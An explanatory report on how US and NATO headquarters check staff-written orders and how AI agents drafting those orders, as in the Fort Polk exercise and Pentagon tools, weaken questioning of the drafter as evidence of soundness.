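# How US and NATO Headquarters Check Staff Work, and What Changes When an AI Agent Writes the Draft

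## How a staff turns guidance into an order, and where the checks fall

In a military headquarters, the commander makes decisions, and the staff gathers information, works out options and writes the commander's decision up as an order. An error in an order can send a unit to the wrong place or leave it without fuel, so US and NATO headquarters check their orders in several ways before anyone acts on them. Officers compare documents with one another, question the people who wrote them, and ask the leaders who must carry out the orders to explain them back. These checks developed in headquarters where the officer presenting a plan had normally helped to write it. Some headquarters now give part of the drafting to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as writing an order from source documents.

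### The commander, the staff and the order

A staff has separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics, communications, artillery and other fires, engineering, and civil affairs. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated record of the facts and assumptions that matter in its field. The chief of staff, called the executive officer in smaller US units, directs the sections, sets their timetable and answers for the quality of their work. Anything the staff prepares for the commander, from an estimate to a finished order, is a staff product. The person or agent who writes it is the drafter, and the officer who presents it aloud is the briefer. The drafter and the briefer are often the same officer, but they don't have to be.

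The main text of an operation order, called the base order, has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. It includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Detail goes into annexes. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), for many years the standard manual on staff work, gave formats for 21 of them, from Annex A on task organization (which units work for whom) to Annex Z on distribution. One planner usually compiles the order from annexes written by different staff sections, so it can have a dozen authors, who may have worked from different versions of the plan.

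### Seven steps from mission to order

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. The fullest public description for working staffs is the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook for battalions, brigades and divisions. The process has seven steps. Staffs generally take them in order but go back when they learn something new.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff collects the higher headquarters' order, maps and its own running estimates. The commander gives initial guidance, the chief of staff draws up a planning timetable, and the headquarters sends its subordinate units a warning order, a short notice that lets them start preparing.
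2. Mission analysis. The staff searches the higher order for specified tasks, which appear in its text, and implied tasks, which do not appear but which the mission requires. An order to seize a town beyond a river implies a crossing. The staff also lists constraints, facts and assumptions, and studies the enemy, terrain, weather and population. It briefs the commander, who then issues an intent and planning guidance.
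3. Course of action development. A course of action is one possible plan. The staff weighs friendly against enemy combat power, generates options, assigns forces to each, and sets each out as a sketch and a written statement.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff war-games the options, working through each friendly move, the likely enemy reaction and the friendly response, and records the results in a table of who does what and when.
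5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the options against criteria that it chose during mission analysis.
6. Course of action approval. The staff recommends an option and the commander decides. A further warning order tells subordinate units what is coming.
7. Order production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, checks it, obtains the commander's approval and issues it. Inside the headquarters, the planners hand the plan to the section that will control the operation.

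The finished order takes much of its text from the earlier steps. The statement of the chosen course of action becomes the concept of operations, and the running estimates become the starting point for the annexes. Planners then use their own knowledge and judgment to fill in whatever the war game did not cover. Those passages are the least examined part of an order because no one checks them until step 7.

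Staffs that are short of time shorten the process and lose some of its checks. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook that draws on observations from deployed units and the Army's combat training centers, reported that units under time pressure often left steps out, and that most trainers thought this often degraded the mission. This finding rests on the judgment of experienced observers rather than on measurement. When time is very short, the Army allows a commander to order the staff to work on only one course of action. This saves the most time but leaves no alternatives to compare. The commander first war-games the course of action mentally, and the staff then refines the result.

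### The joint and NATO counterparts

Headquarters that command several services together use the joint planning process, which, like the Army's, has seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, the same four steps for courses of action, and development of the plan or order. It differs in scale and audience. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, joint planning produces campaign and contingency plans, and it supports an exchange between commanders and senior civilians that helps the president and the secretary of defense decide when and how to use force. Crisis planning follows the same process, almost always with little time. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, an extract from a commercial study guide, describes cases in which mission analysis continues until the operation ends and the staff repeats steps four to seven whenever new requirements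 arrive. Such a headquarters has to repeat its checks each time the plan changes.

NATO covers the same process in several documents. AJP-5, the alliance's joint doctrine for planning operations, sets out the general sequence: initiation, mission analysis, development, analysis and comparison of courses of action, the commander's decision, and then a concept of operations and a plan. The Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive turns this sequence into procedure for NATO's strategic and operational headquarters. It adds an appreciation of the situation before planning starts and separates the concept of operations from the full operation plan. A higher authority approves the concept before the staff completes the plan, so NATO planners face an outside review at a point where a US brigade staff would keep writing. APP-28 covers tactical planning for land forces, the same level as the US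 Army's process, and closely resembles that process from receipt of the mission to the production of orders.

### Document, drafter and receiver

A check can test the document, the drafter or the receiver, the subordinate leader who must carry out the order.

Testing the document means comparing its text with other text or with known facts. If the base order moves four battalions and the sustainment annex provides fuel for only three, an officer can find the defect without knowing who wrote either passage. Testing the drafter means asking questions whose answers are not in the document, such as why the reserve waits at a particular bridge, which alternatives the planner rejected, and what would change the recommendation. A good answer gives the commander a reason to trust parts of the plan that nobody has time to examine. Testing the receiver means asking subordinate leaders to explain the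 order in their own words, so that the commander can check whether they understood it as intended.

The Army designed confirmation briefs and back briefs to test the people who receive an order. Subordinate leaders give the commander a confirmation brief immediately after they receive the order. According to the U.S. Army's 2020 guide, the commander should learn from it that they understand the intent, the mission and concept of operations, their own unit's tasks and purposes, and how their mission relates to those of other units. In a back brief, which comes later, they explain how they intend to accomplish the mission. The guide's list does not include whether the order is right, so a battalion commander can give a flawless confirmation brief of an order that rests on a false assumption about the enemy. If several leaders misread the same sentence, their briefs may expose bad drafting,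 but that is not the purpose of the briefs.

### The checks on a 72-hour timeline

How much checking an order gets depends heavily on the time available. The Army's rule is that a headquarters should use no more than one-third of the time between receiving a mission and executing it to plan and issue its own order, leaving the rest for subordinate units to plan and prepare.

Suppose a brigade receives a mission at 0200 on Monday for execution at 0200 on Thursday. Its staff gets a third of those 72 hours, so it must issue its order by 0200 on Tuesday, leaving the battalions 48 hours. A battalion that follows the same rule keeps 16 hours and leaves its companies 32. A company that does the same keeps 10 hours 40 minutes and leaves its platoons 21 hours 20 minutes. If the brigade overruns by six hours, the platoons get only 18 hours 40 minutes, even if the battalion and company follow the rule.

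In practice the staff has less than 24 hours. In the Army guide's example, the order briefing falls at 0200, but the commander wants to deliver it in person and subordinate commanders need hours to travel. Moving the briefing to 2000 on Monday leaves the staff 18 hours. The guide also describes setting aside 25 percent of the time for contingencies before dividing the rest. Applied to the full 72 hours, that leaves 54, and the staff's third is again 18.

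Under the guide's rule of thumb, a staff spends half of its planning time on the first three steps and half on the last four, including about 15 to 20 percent on producing the order. That is 3.6 to 4.8 hours if the staff has 24 hours to plan, and 2.7 to 3.6 hours if it has 18. The last of the writing and several checks must all fit into this time. The staff reconciles the order, making sure that the base order and its annexes are complete and agree with one another, and does a crosswalk, comparing the order with those of higher and adjacent headquarters. The commander then reviews the result. Commanders normally sign only the base order, although the guide advises them to review the annexes first.

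The table places the checks on the brigade's 72 hours, using the full 24 for planning. The hours are approximate.

| Hours after receipt | Stage | Check | What it mainly tests | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receipt of mission | Ten-minute confirmation brief inside the staff | Receiver (the staff, as readers of the higher order) | Optional Army technique |
| 8 | End of mission analysis | Mission analysis briefing to the commander | Document and drafter | Doctrine |
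| 8–20 | Courses of action | Red team, a group apart from the planners that challenges their reasoning | Document, and the assumptions behind it | Described in doctrine; optional |
| 12–20 | Course of action analysis | War game | Document (the plan in draft) | Doctrine |
| Shortly before 20 | Preparation for the decision | Murder board, a panel of colleagues who question the briefer harshly | Drafter or briefer | Custom |
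| 20 | Course of action approval | Decision briefing | Document and drafter | Doctrine |
| 20–24 | Order production | Chief-of-staff review, reconciliation, crosswalk, commander's approval | Document | Doctrine; the form of the review varies |
| 24 | Issue of the order | Confirmation briefs | Receiver | Doctrine |
| 24–72 | Preparation | Handover from planners to current operations | Receiver (inside the headquarters) | Doctrine |
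| 24–72 | Preparation | Back briefs | Receiver | Doctrine |
| Before 72 | Preparation | Rehearsals, in which units practice the plan together | Receiver, and the timing of the plan | Doctrine |

The commander does more in the mission analysis briefing than the table shows. The Center for Army Lessons Learned advises commanders to do their own analysis while the staff works, so that they can quickly judge the staff's version against it. This comparison works on a product from any source, provided the commander has actually done the analysis.

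Most direct questioning of the drafter happens around two briefings, at about hours 8 and 20, before the text of the order is finished. After that, the checks focus on the document and then on the receivers. The main exception is the second of two techniques that the Army suggests for reconciliation. In the first, a senior officer such as the chief of staff reads the whole order and looks for gaps. In the second, the staff meets and each section briefs its own part aloud while that officer listens for inconsistencies, which gives at least a chance to ask an author what a passage means.

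### Doctrine, custom and the manuals in force

Doctrine defines reconciliation, the crosswalk, the confirmation brief, the back brief and the rehearsal, and states the purpose of each. It also makes the chief of staff responsible for the quality of staff work, but largely leaves each headquarters to set its review methods in its standing procedures. Doctrine covers red teams too, though they are not a step in the seven-step process. The Joint Staff issued a doctrine note on command red teams in 2016, and NATO has a handbook for similar work, which it calls alternative analysis. The murder board is a custom that staffs pass on by practice, and its rigor depends on who sits on the panel.

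Even a check defined in doctrine is not always compulsory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as paramount. The Army's guide presents much of its detail as techniques, which a unit may adopt or ignore.

The Army reorganized its planning manuals in 2022, and older copies still circulate. *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (Stenson, 2022) announced a new FM 5-0, on planning and orders, and a new FM 6-0, on the people, processes, networks and command posts that make up the command and control system. The decision-making process, running estimates and order formats moved from FM 6-0 to FM 5-0. The new FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (U.S. Army, 2022), replaced chapters 4, 8 to 10, 14 and 15 and appendices A to D of the 2014 FM 6-0, but not its chapters on briefings and rehearsals.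 The whole 2014 manual is nevertheless out of force, so it can show how the Army used to describe a check but is not an authority on current procedure.

Secondary references also mention a 2024 edition of FM 5-0, but the official announcement is for the 2022 edition. Anyone citing the manual by paragraph should first check the Army Publishing Directorate's catalogue. The Army's 2020 guide takes its definition of the confirmation brief from ADP 5-0, the shorter publication on the operations process, dated July 2019. The guide predates the 2022 reorganization, so its references to FM 6-0 for planning point to the old edition.

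JP 5-0 governs joint planning, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* calls it the keystone document. *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*, a notice from the Simons Center at Fort Leavenworth, dates the revision of JP 5-0 to December 2020. The full list of joint publications is behind a government login, so a later edition could be in force without appearing on the public page. Publicly circulating copies of the NATO documents are dated May 2019 for AJP-5, November 2019 for APP-28 and January 2021 for version 3.0 of the planning directive, and NATO may have revised any of them since.

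## What AI agents now draft in military headquarters

In late 2026, US staffs have several AI systems that can draft text, and the main practical difference among them is the network each runs on. An order for a real operation is usually classified, so a staff can't draft it on an unclassified system.

### The tools, and when each arrived

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the platform may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

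In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million seemed to use it almost every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, also reported his plan to bring the same commercial models to secret and top-secret networks. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that weekly figure to an official. Mazol may have quoted an older count, since the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform.

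Neither figure shows how many people write staff products with it. OpenAI lists the intended uses of its version as summarizing policy, drafting contracting materials and internal reports, and supporting planning. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take 200 staff hours and that the tool could help finish in five. This was an illustration, not a measured result. Users also build their own agents on the platform, and the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, counted hundreds of thousands of them by June 2026. That total doesn't separate simple assistants from agents that draft plans. Some of the work reaches headquarters that write orders. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team streamlining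 workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, runs on classified networks. It puts drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data on one map, and staffs use it mainly to find and strike targets. CSIS, a Washington research center, describes three Maven tools that rely on language models in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's own information, and Maven Logic lets users build functions without writing code. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every level of command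 from October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

The language model inside Maven has been changing. Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024, and Claude then powered Maven's language tools. In 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks, but when CSIS wrote in mid-2026 it was unclear which of them would run in Maven. Accounts of drafting in Maven from early 2026 may therefore describe a model that staffs no longer have.

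Thunderforge aims more directly at planning. This program of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gives AI agents to planners at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, says independent testers found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. The item doesn't name the testers or explain how they judged quality. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's own guide, applies the same figure to all strategic and operational planning time, although mission analysis is only one of the seven planning steps. The study hasn't been published, so the figure remains a vendor's claim.

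NATO has its own version of Maven. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, NATO's communications agency completed the purchase on March 25, 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, and planned to have it in use within 30 days. Neither that article nor CSIS reports which documents NATO staffs draft with it, so the evidence on drafting is almost entirely American.

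### The Fort Polk rotation

The fullest public account of an AI tool writing a tactical order is a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division. It describes the brigade's rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army units train in large field exercises.

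One brigade staff used an AI tool to draft its order from a transcript of officers talking through the plan. Twelve hours into the planning cycle, the lead plans officer described a complex defensive operation in sequence, covering terrain, routes, phase lines, objectives, the positions from which some units would support others by fire, the transitions between phases, and the branches, or alternatives, if something went differently. The intelligence and fire support officers added detail in their own fields. A transcription tool recorded the 20-minute discussion, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

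The brigade used AI at four other points:

- When the division's order arrived, a tool pulled out specified and implied tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked the results, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour.
- During mission analysis a separate tool turned source documents into a structured draft, which the operations officer took into the briefing. The staff still decided which tasks were essential, which assumptions to make and how to assess risk.
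- Once the scheme of maneuver was settled, a tool drafted warning orders, order paragraphs, timelines and synchronization products. It also absorbed much of the work of updating them all after each change.
- The executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main effort breached 30 minutes early, and took them to the synchronization meeting.

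The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map rather than asking AI for them.

The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each and kept to the one-third rule. That rule allows 24 hours on a 72-hour mission, so the tools did not get the order out much before the deadline. The captains say the benefit was that the commander and staff had more time to think before the order went out. They also say the brigade worked much faster than most do at a training center, but they give no figures for other brigades and do not estimate how long their own staff would have taken without the tools.

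Several kinds of error turned up in the machine's output:

- Incorrect unit designations, which could send a task to the wrong unit.
- Inverted phase lines. A phase line is a named line on the map that units use to coordinate their movement. If an order swaps two of them, a battalion may halt or report at the wrong place.
- Invented control measures. These are the boundaries, objectives, phase lines and other markings that regulate where units move and fire. The tool produced plausible names that did not exist in the original order.
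- Time and distance calculations that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes.

The captains write that the staff's section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. Any one of the errors, they add, could have led to a missed linkup or to units firing on their own side. The captains don't report how many errors there were, how long the corrections took or whether any errors reached a subordinate unit, and they could list only the errors that somebody noticed.

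Some of the invented detail may appear because an order requires more than the officer said. Twenty minutes of speech is perhaps 3,000 words, too few to fill a brigade order and all its annexes. A tool that fills the whole format has to take the rest from the division's order or the staff's other documents, or make it up.

The article doesn't name the tools or the models behind them. It says they ran in a connected, unclassified training environment, and it warns that tools relying on commercial cloud services may not work in combat. The list is good evidence that polished orders can contain such faults. But a staff using a newer model in December 2026 may see fewer of these errors, or different ones, so the list is poor evidence of how often they occur now.

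### Three ways to divide the drafting

Reported uses differ in how much of the thinking a human does before the AI writes. In a write-up, an officer states the plan and the tool puts it into the required format. In draft-and-edit, the tool composes a first version from source documents and an officer corrects it. In approve-only, agents draft and assemble the parts, and a human only accepts or rejects the result.

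| Arrangement | What the human supplies | Reported cases | Setting and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | The plan and its reasons, spoken or in notes | Fort Polk draft order from the transcript | Field exercise; 2026 article, models not named |
| Draft-and-edit | Corrections and judgment after the first draft | Fort Polk warning order and mission analysis; planning at US Forces Japan; Marine students' mission analysis | Exercise; live campaign planning, article of February 2026; exercises of 2024–25 |
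| Approve-only | Acceptance or rejection | No reported case in an operational headquarters; the nearest is a simulated corps headquarters | Classroom exercise, 2024–25 school year |

One headquarters can use more than one arrangement for the same order, as the Fort Polk brigade did. Of these arrangements, the write-up is the one in which staff best understand the draft. The plans officer who had described the operation for 20 minutes could explain why the reserve waited where it did, regardless of who typed the paragraph.

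Having a model draft and a person edit depends on the editor's ability to spot errors. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) reported on the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where a small number of students had access to a language model in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. Surveys and usage data showed that students used it most during mission analysis and were more likely to use it outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. Chapa and Cantu think this shows where the tool is most valuable, and they recommend fixed checkpoints at which planning teams must use it. But an artillery officer in a logistics post is also poorly equipped to notice a wrong fuel calculation. At Fort Polk, section chiefs found the errors while reading about their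 own fields.

The exercise closest to approve-only took place at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division for two weeks. One Medical Service officer, who had little experience of targeting or of planning intelligence collection, played the corps headquarters that sent them guidance and intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), by the instructor Thad Weist, explains that the faculty gave an AI system two collections of documents, one with doctrine and the corps order and the other with the division's own plans. The system used these to write enemy updates, damage assessments and 24-hour summaries for three divisions. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely run past three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 pages with the AI system and included updated versions of the commander's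 intent.

By the third day, the faculty was feeding the system's earlier summaries back into it, and it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. This does little harm in a simulation. The system made up a mass migration behind the division's lines, which gave the students a useful problem, but the same paragraph in a real intelligence summary would be a false report. Weist himself warns of plausible errors and of long but shallow products. He doesn't say how closely anyone checked the 20 pages before they went to the students. Draft-and-edit becomes approve-only when there is too little time to check, so an officer who has five minutes for a 20-page draft is only approving it, even if the unit's procedures call the step editing.

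### Who should draft what

The Fort Polk captains would keep AI out of the commander's own decisions. Their staff did not use it to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders. They base these limits on command responsibility, which they see as the reason the Army commissions officers, rather than on any regulation. They want each unit to write the limits into its standing procedures before the unit is under operational pressure, and to name an officer to validate each type of product. Their recommendation is less strict than their practice. It prohibits a machine from writing the intent "without explicit human validation", which a hurried staff could read as permission for a machine to write the intent and a human to approve it.

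Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, used models for much more of the conceptual work. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes campaign planning there, mostly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet inside Maven. The planners also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several companies. They used the models to write frames, which are accounts of the command's roles, missions and functions. Each frame organized the tasks neatly and read plausibly, but each failed in a different place, usually because it put one of the command's roles above another. US Forces Japan has to handle military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy at the same time, under different authorities.

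New frames took little effort to make, so the team generated several and studied where each one failed. The planners then recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, instead of forcing them into a single scheme. The failures were useful because the planners knew the command well enough to see them. Denzel thinks the usual outcome is worse, because a model will fit an awkward problem into doctrinal categories so smoothly that readers may not notice the distortion. He has also watched staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as though it were a decision. He wants staffs to give commanders several AI-generated frames, with an analysis of where each one fails.

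The two accounts disagree about whether a machine should offer concepts at all, partly because they deal with different tasks. A campaign plan leaves time to try one way of framing the problem and discard it, while a brigade staff has a day to write an order. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, divides staff work into five stages: the requirement, its assignment, analysis, the deliverable and implementation. He would gladly automate assignment, since a tool with access to organization charts and regulations can route a task faster and more accurately than an officer. He considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. He argues that officers should work out who, what, when, where and why for themselves before they open the tool, or the staff won't be able to explain its conclusions "beyond copying and pasting model text."

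Denzel's planners benefited from problem frames written by AI, but they were experienced, and they compared several frames instead of editing a single one. Their approach answers part of Canter's worry, but a staff that asks for one draft and improves it lacks that protection. All three accounts rest on their authors' own experience, and none compares staffs that framed the problem first with staffs that began from an AI draft.

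Cody Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, would go beyond approve-only. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he argues that the military should treat agents as subordinates who receive a mission and an intent and carry on when communications fail. He proposes year-long pilot units of ten people: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. Agents would do everything else, including issuing taskings that no human wrote. The pilots would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force. His experience with agents of this kind comes from a hobby project in his basement, which he concedes doesn't translate to a fight.

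Nichols does not think that an agent can share the blame. A commander can retrain, relieve or punish a human subordinate, but an agent has no career and no guilty mind in law, so responsibility falls on the commander who fielded it. He also points out that many agents may run on copies of the same model, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once. If agents draft every annex, the same mistake could appear in each, and comparing the annexes would not reveal it.

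Canter reaches the same conclusion about blame, calling AI tools "fundamentally not responsible entities", but he wants a human to own every task. In practice, they differ over whether a commander can answer for text that nobody on the staff has read. Nichols would manage that risk by testing agents on real missions beforehand and by preserving model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. Those records would help an investigator after a failure, but not a battalion commander whose order has a wrong phase line that morning.

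### Who answers for a machine-drafted product

Existing rules make people responsible for how AI is used. The Fort Polk captains cite the Defense Department's framework for responsible AI, which requires systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and humans to be accountable for their use. NATO's 2021 AI strategy also calls for clear human responsibility for AI applications. Joint Base San Antonio reports that GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it provides.

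These general principles don't specify which officer is responsible for a particular paragraph. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems doesn't either, because, as Nichols notes, it excludes systems that are not weapons. A national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command", but a tool that drafts a sustainment annex still isn't a weapon. The captains expect the Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, to eventually need a chapter on staff work with AI.

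Until then, the chief of staff and the commander are responsible for an order, whether a person or an AI agent drafted it. But the commander normally signs only the base order, and staffs have the most reason to use AI for the annexes. The captains' proposal would name one officer to validate each annex. This would make clear who is to blame for errors, but the officer would still need to know the subject and have time to read the draft.

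## What a check learns from the person who wrote the document

Naming an officer to validate each annex gives the commander someone to question. The questions help only if that officer's answers are evidence about the annex. The answers usually are when a staff writes its own orders, because the officer took part in the thinking behind the text.

### Why answers are evidence about a text

Suppose an engineer captain writes the paragraph of an order that covers a river crossing. She chose one site and rejected two others, one because its far bank was soft and the other because it was within range of enemy guns. The order mentions neither the rejected sites nor her reasons, but she remembers them. She also knows which of her figures is least certain, perhaps the time it takes to build the bridge, and a commander who sees her hesitate over it knows to question it. She will work for the same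 commander next month, so she has a reason to check the figure beforehand and to admit a weakness before he finds it.

Questions also expose careless work. A captain who took the first crossing site on the map can't say what was wrong with the others. The commander has time to ask about only two or three points and has to judge the rest of the annex from the answers. This works because the same person wrote the whole annex with the same care. If an agent drafted it and an officer studied only the likely questions, the commander can infer little about the fuel table from a good answer about the crossing site.

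Questioning the person who wrote a document has always missed some errors, because a planner who believes a false report about the enemy will defend the resulting plan confidently and in detail.

### How much a good defense should change the commander's mind

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence for a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a staff product is sound, meaning that its facts and reasoning are good enough to act on. The evidence is a good defense, in which the briefer answers the commander's questions convincingly. If sound and unsound products get good defenses equally often, the ratio is 1 and a good defense is not evidence that the product is sound.

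Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of a staff's products are sound, so the odds that a given product is sound are 4 to 1. Drafters defend their sound products well 90 percent of the time and their unsound ones 30 percent of the time. A good defense is therefore three times as likely when the product is sound (a likelihood ratio of 3), which raises the odds to 12 to 1. After hearing one, the commander should be about 92 percent confident that the product is sound.

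Suppose a fluent briefer presents text that an agent wrote. He defends 90 percent of sound products well, as before, but also 80 percent of unsound ones, because he is good at briefing and the text gives him plausible reasons. The ratio falls to 90/80, or 1.125, and the odds rise only to 4.5 to 1. After an equally good briefing, the commander should be only 82 percent confident that the product is sound, up from 80 percent beforehand.

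A failed defense also becomes less informative. When drafters defend their own work, a sound product fails 10 percent of the time and an unsound one 70 percent, so a failure lowers the chance that the product is sound to 36 percent. With the fluent briefer, the failure rates are 10 and 20 percent, and a failure lowers that chance only to 67 percent.

Like fluency, a briefer's poor knowledge of the agent's text can hide whether the text is sound, because the briefer may stumble either way. The table adds such a briefer, who defends 50 percent of sound products and 40 percent of unsound ones well, and applies all three cases to 100 products, of which 80 are sound.

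| | Drafter defends own product | Fluent briefer, agent's text | Uninformed briefer, agent's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound products defended well (of 80) | 72 | 72 | 40 |
| Unsound products defended well (of 20) | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Chance of soundness after a good defense | 92% | 82% | 83% |
| Chance of soundness after a failed defense | 36% | 67% | 77% |

The uninformed briefer's failures expose 12 of the 20 unsound products, but they also cast doubt on 40 sound ones, and a staff with four hours left can't rework them all.

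Better drafting could make up for a weaker check. If 91 percent of the agent's products were sound, a good defense by the fluent briefer would again leave the commander 92 percent confident in the product. Almost all of that confidence would come from the agent's record, so he would need to know that record. The Fort Polk captains listed the kinds of error their tools made but did not report how often the errors occurred.

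### Where the link has already weakened

Economists have measured a similar loss in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal. Before language models spread, workers who tailored their proposals to the job were more likely to complete it successfully, and employers were willing to pay them more. Afterward, tailoring no longer predicted success. When Galdin and Silbert modeled a market in which proposals carry no information about ability, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

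Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the same platform and found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52 percent after an AI writing tool became available. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead. Similarly, a chief of staff can no longer take a thorough, well-organized annex as a sign that somebody spent hours on it.

Questioning the writer is the obvious substitute. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes New York University students who handed in thoughtful project analyses but often couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. The two teachers found the gap too consistent to blame on nerves. Those students resemble the uninformed briefer in the table.

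Such questioning may reveal more about the person than about the work. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had an AI examiner question 247 computing students at Bar-Ilan University about specific lines of their own programs, which the course allowed them to write with AI. A separate AI reviewer graded the programs without seeing the examination. On the exercise the researchers had chosen for their main test, with 216 students, the correlation between the examination score and the program grade was −0.07, in effect zero. The examination score's correlation with students' grade averages was 0.42.

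If that held for staff products, a commander would learn from a good defense that he has a capable officer, but he would learn nothing about the annex. But on the two exercises with automatic tests, about 99 percent of the examined students scored 90 or higher, so there were few bad programs for a poor defense to expose. The study also can't show that AI caused the separation, because it had no group working without AI. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs worked struggled to explain them.

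### What people remember of text an AI wrote for them

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on this, described in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They split 54 people from Boston-area universities into three groups of 18, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. An interviewer then asked them to quote a sentence from their essay and say how much of the essay was their own. Kosmyna and colleagues report that after the first essay, none of the ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly, while only two or three people in each of the other groups failed to do so. Nine of the 18 ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of the essay, compared with 16 of the 18 who used no tools.

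In the second and third sessions everyone knew the question was coming, and the number of ChatGPT users who failed was lower, at four and then six, compared with two in each of the other groups. An officer preparing for a decision briefing also expects questions and can study the text. Preparing this way will make some uninformed briefers fluent.

In a 2026 comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the paper reports one result from a fourth session in opposite directions in two places. Their most relevant objection here is that reciting a sentence is different from understanding an argument. The interviewers did ask people to summarize their main arguments, which is much closer to what a commander asks, but the paper gives no results for that question. On the web page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the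 study's own researchers ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary.

Later experiments, mostly on computer code, found smaller but clearer effects. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues (2026) gave 55 students three short programming tasks to do with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89 percent against 69 percent for the web search group. But they averaged 41 percent against 53 on ten questions about the tasks and their own solutions, and 48 percent of them could accurately recall a line of their code, against 85 percent of the others. They credited themselves with 45 percent of what they submitted, against 81 percent. The gap in recall was almost the same two days later.

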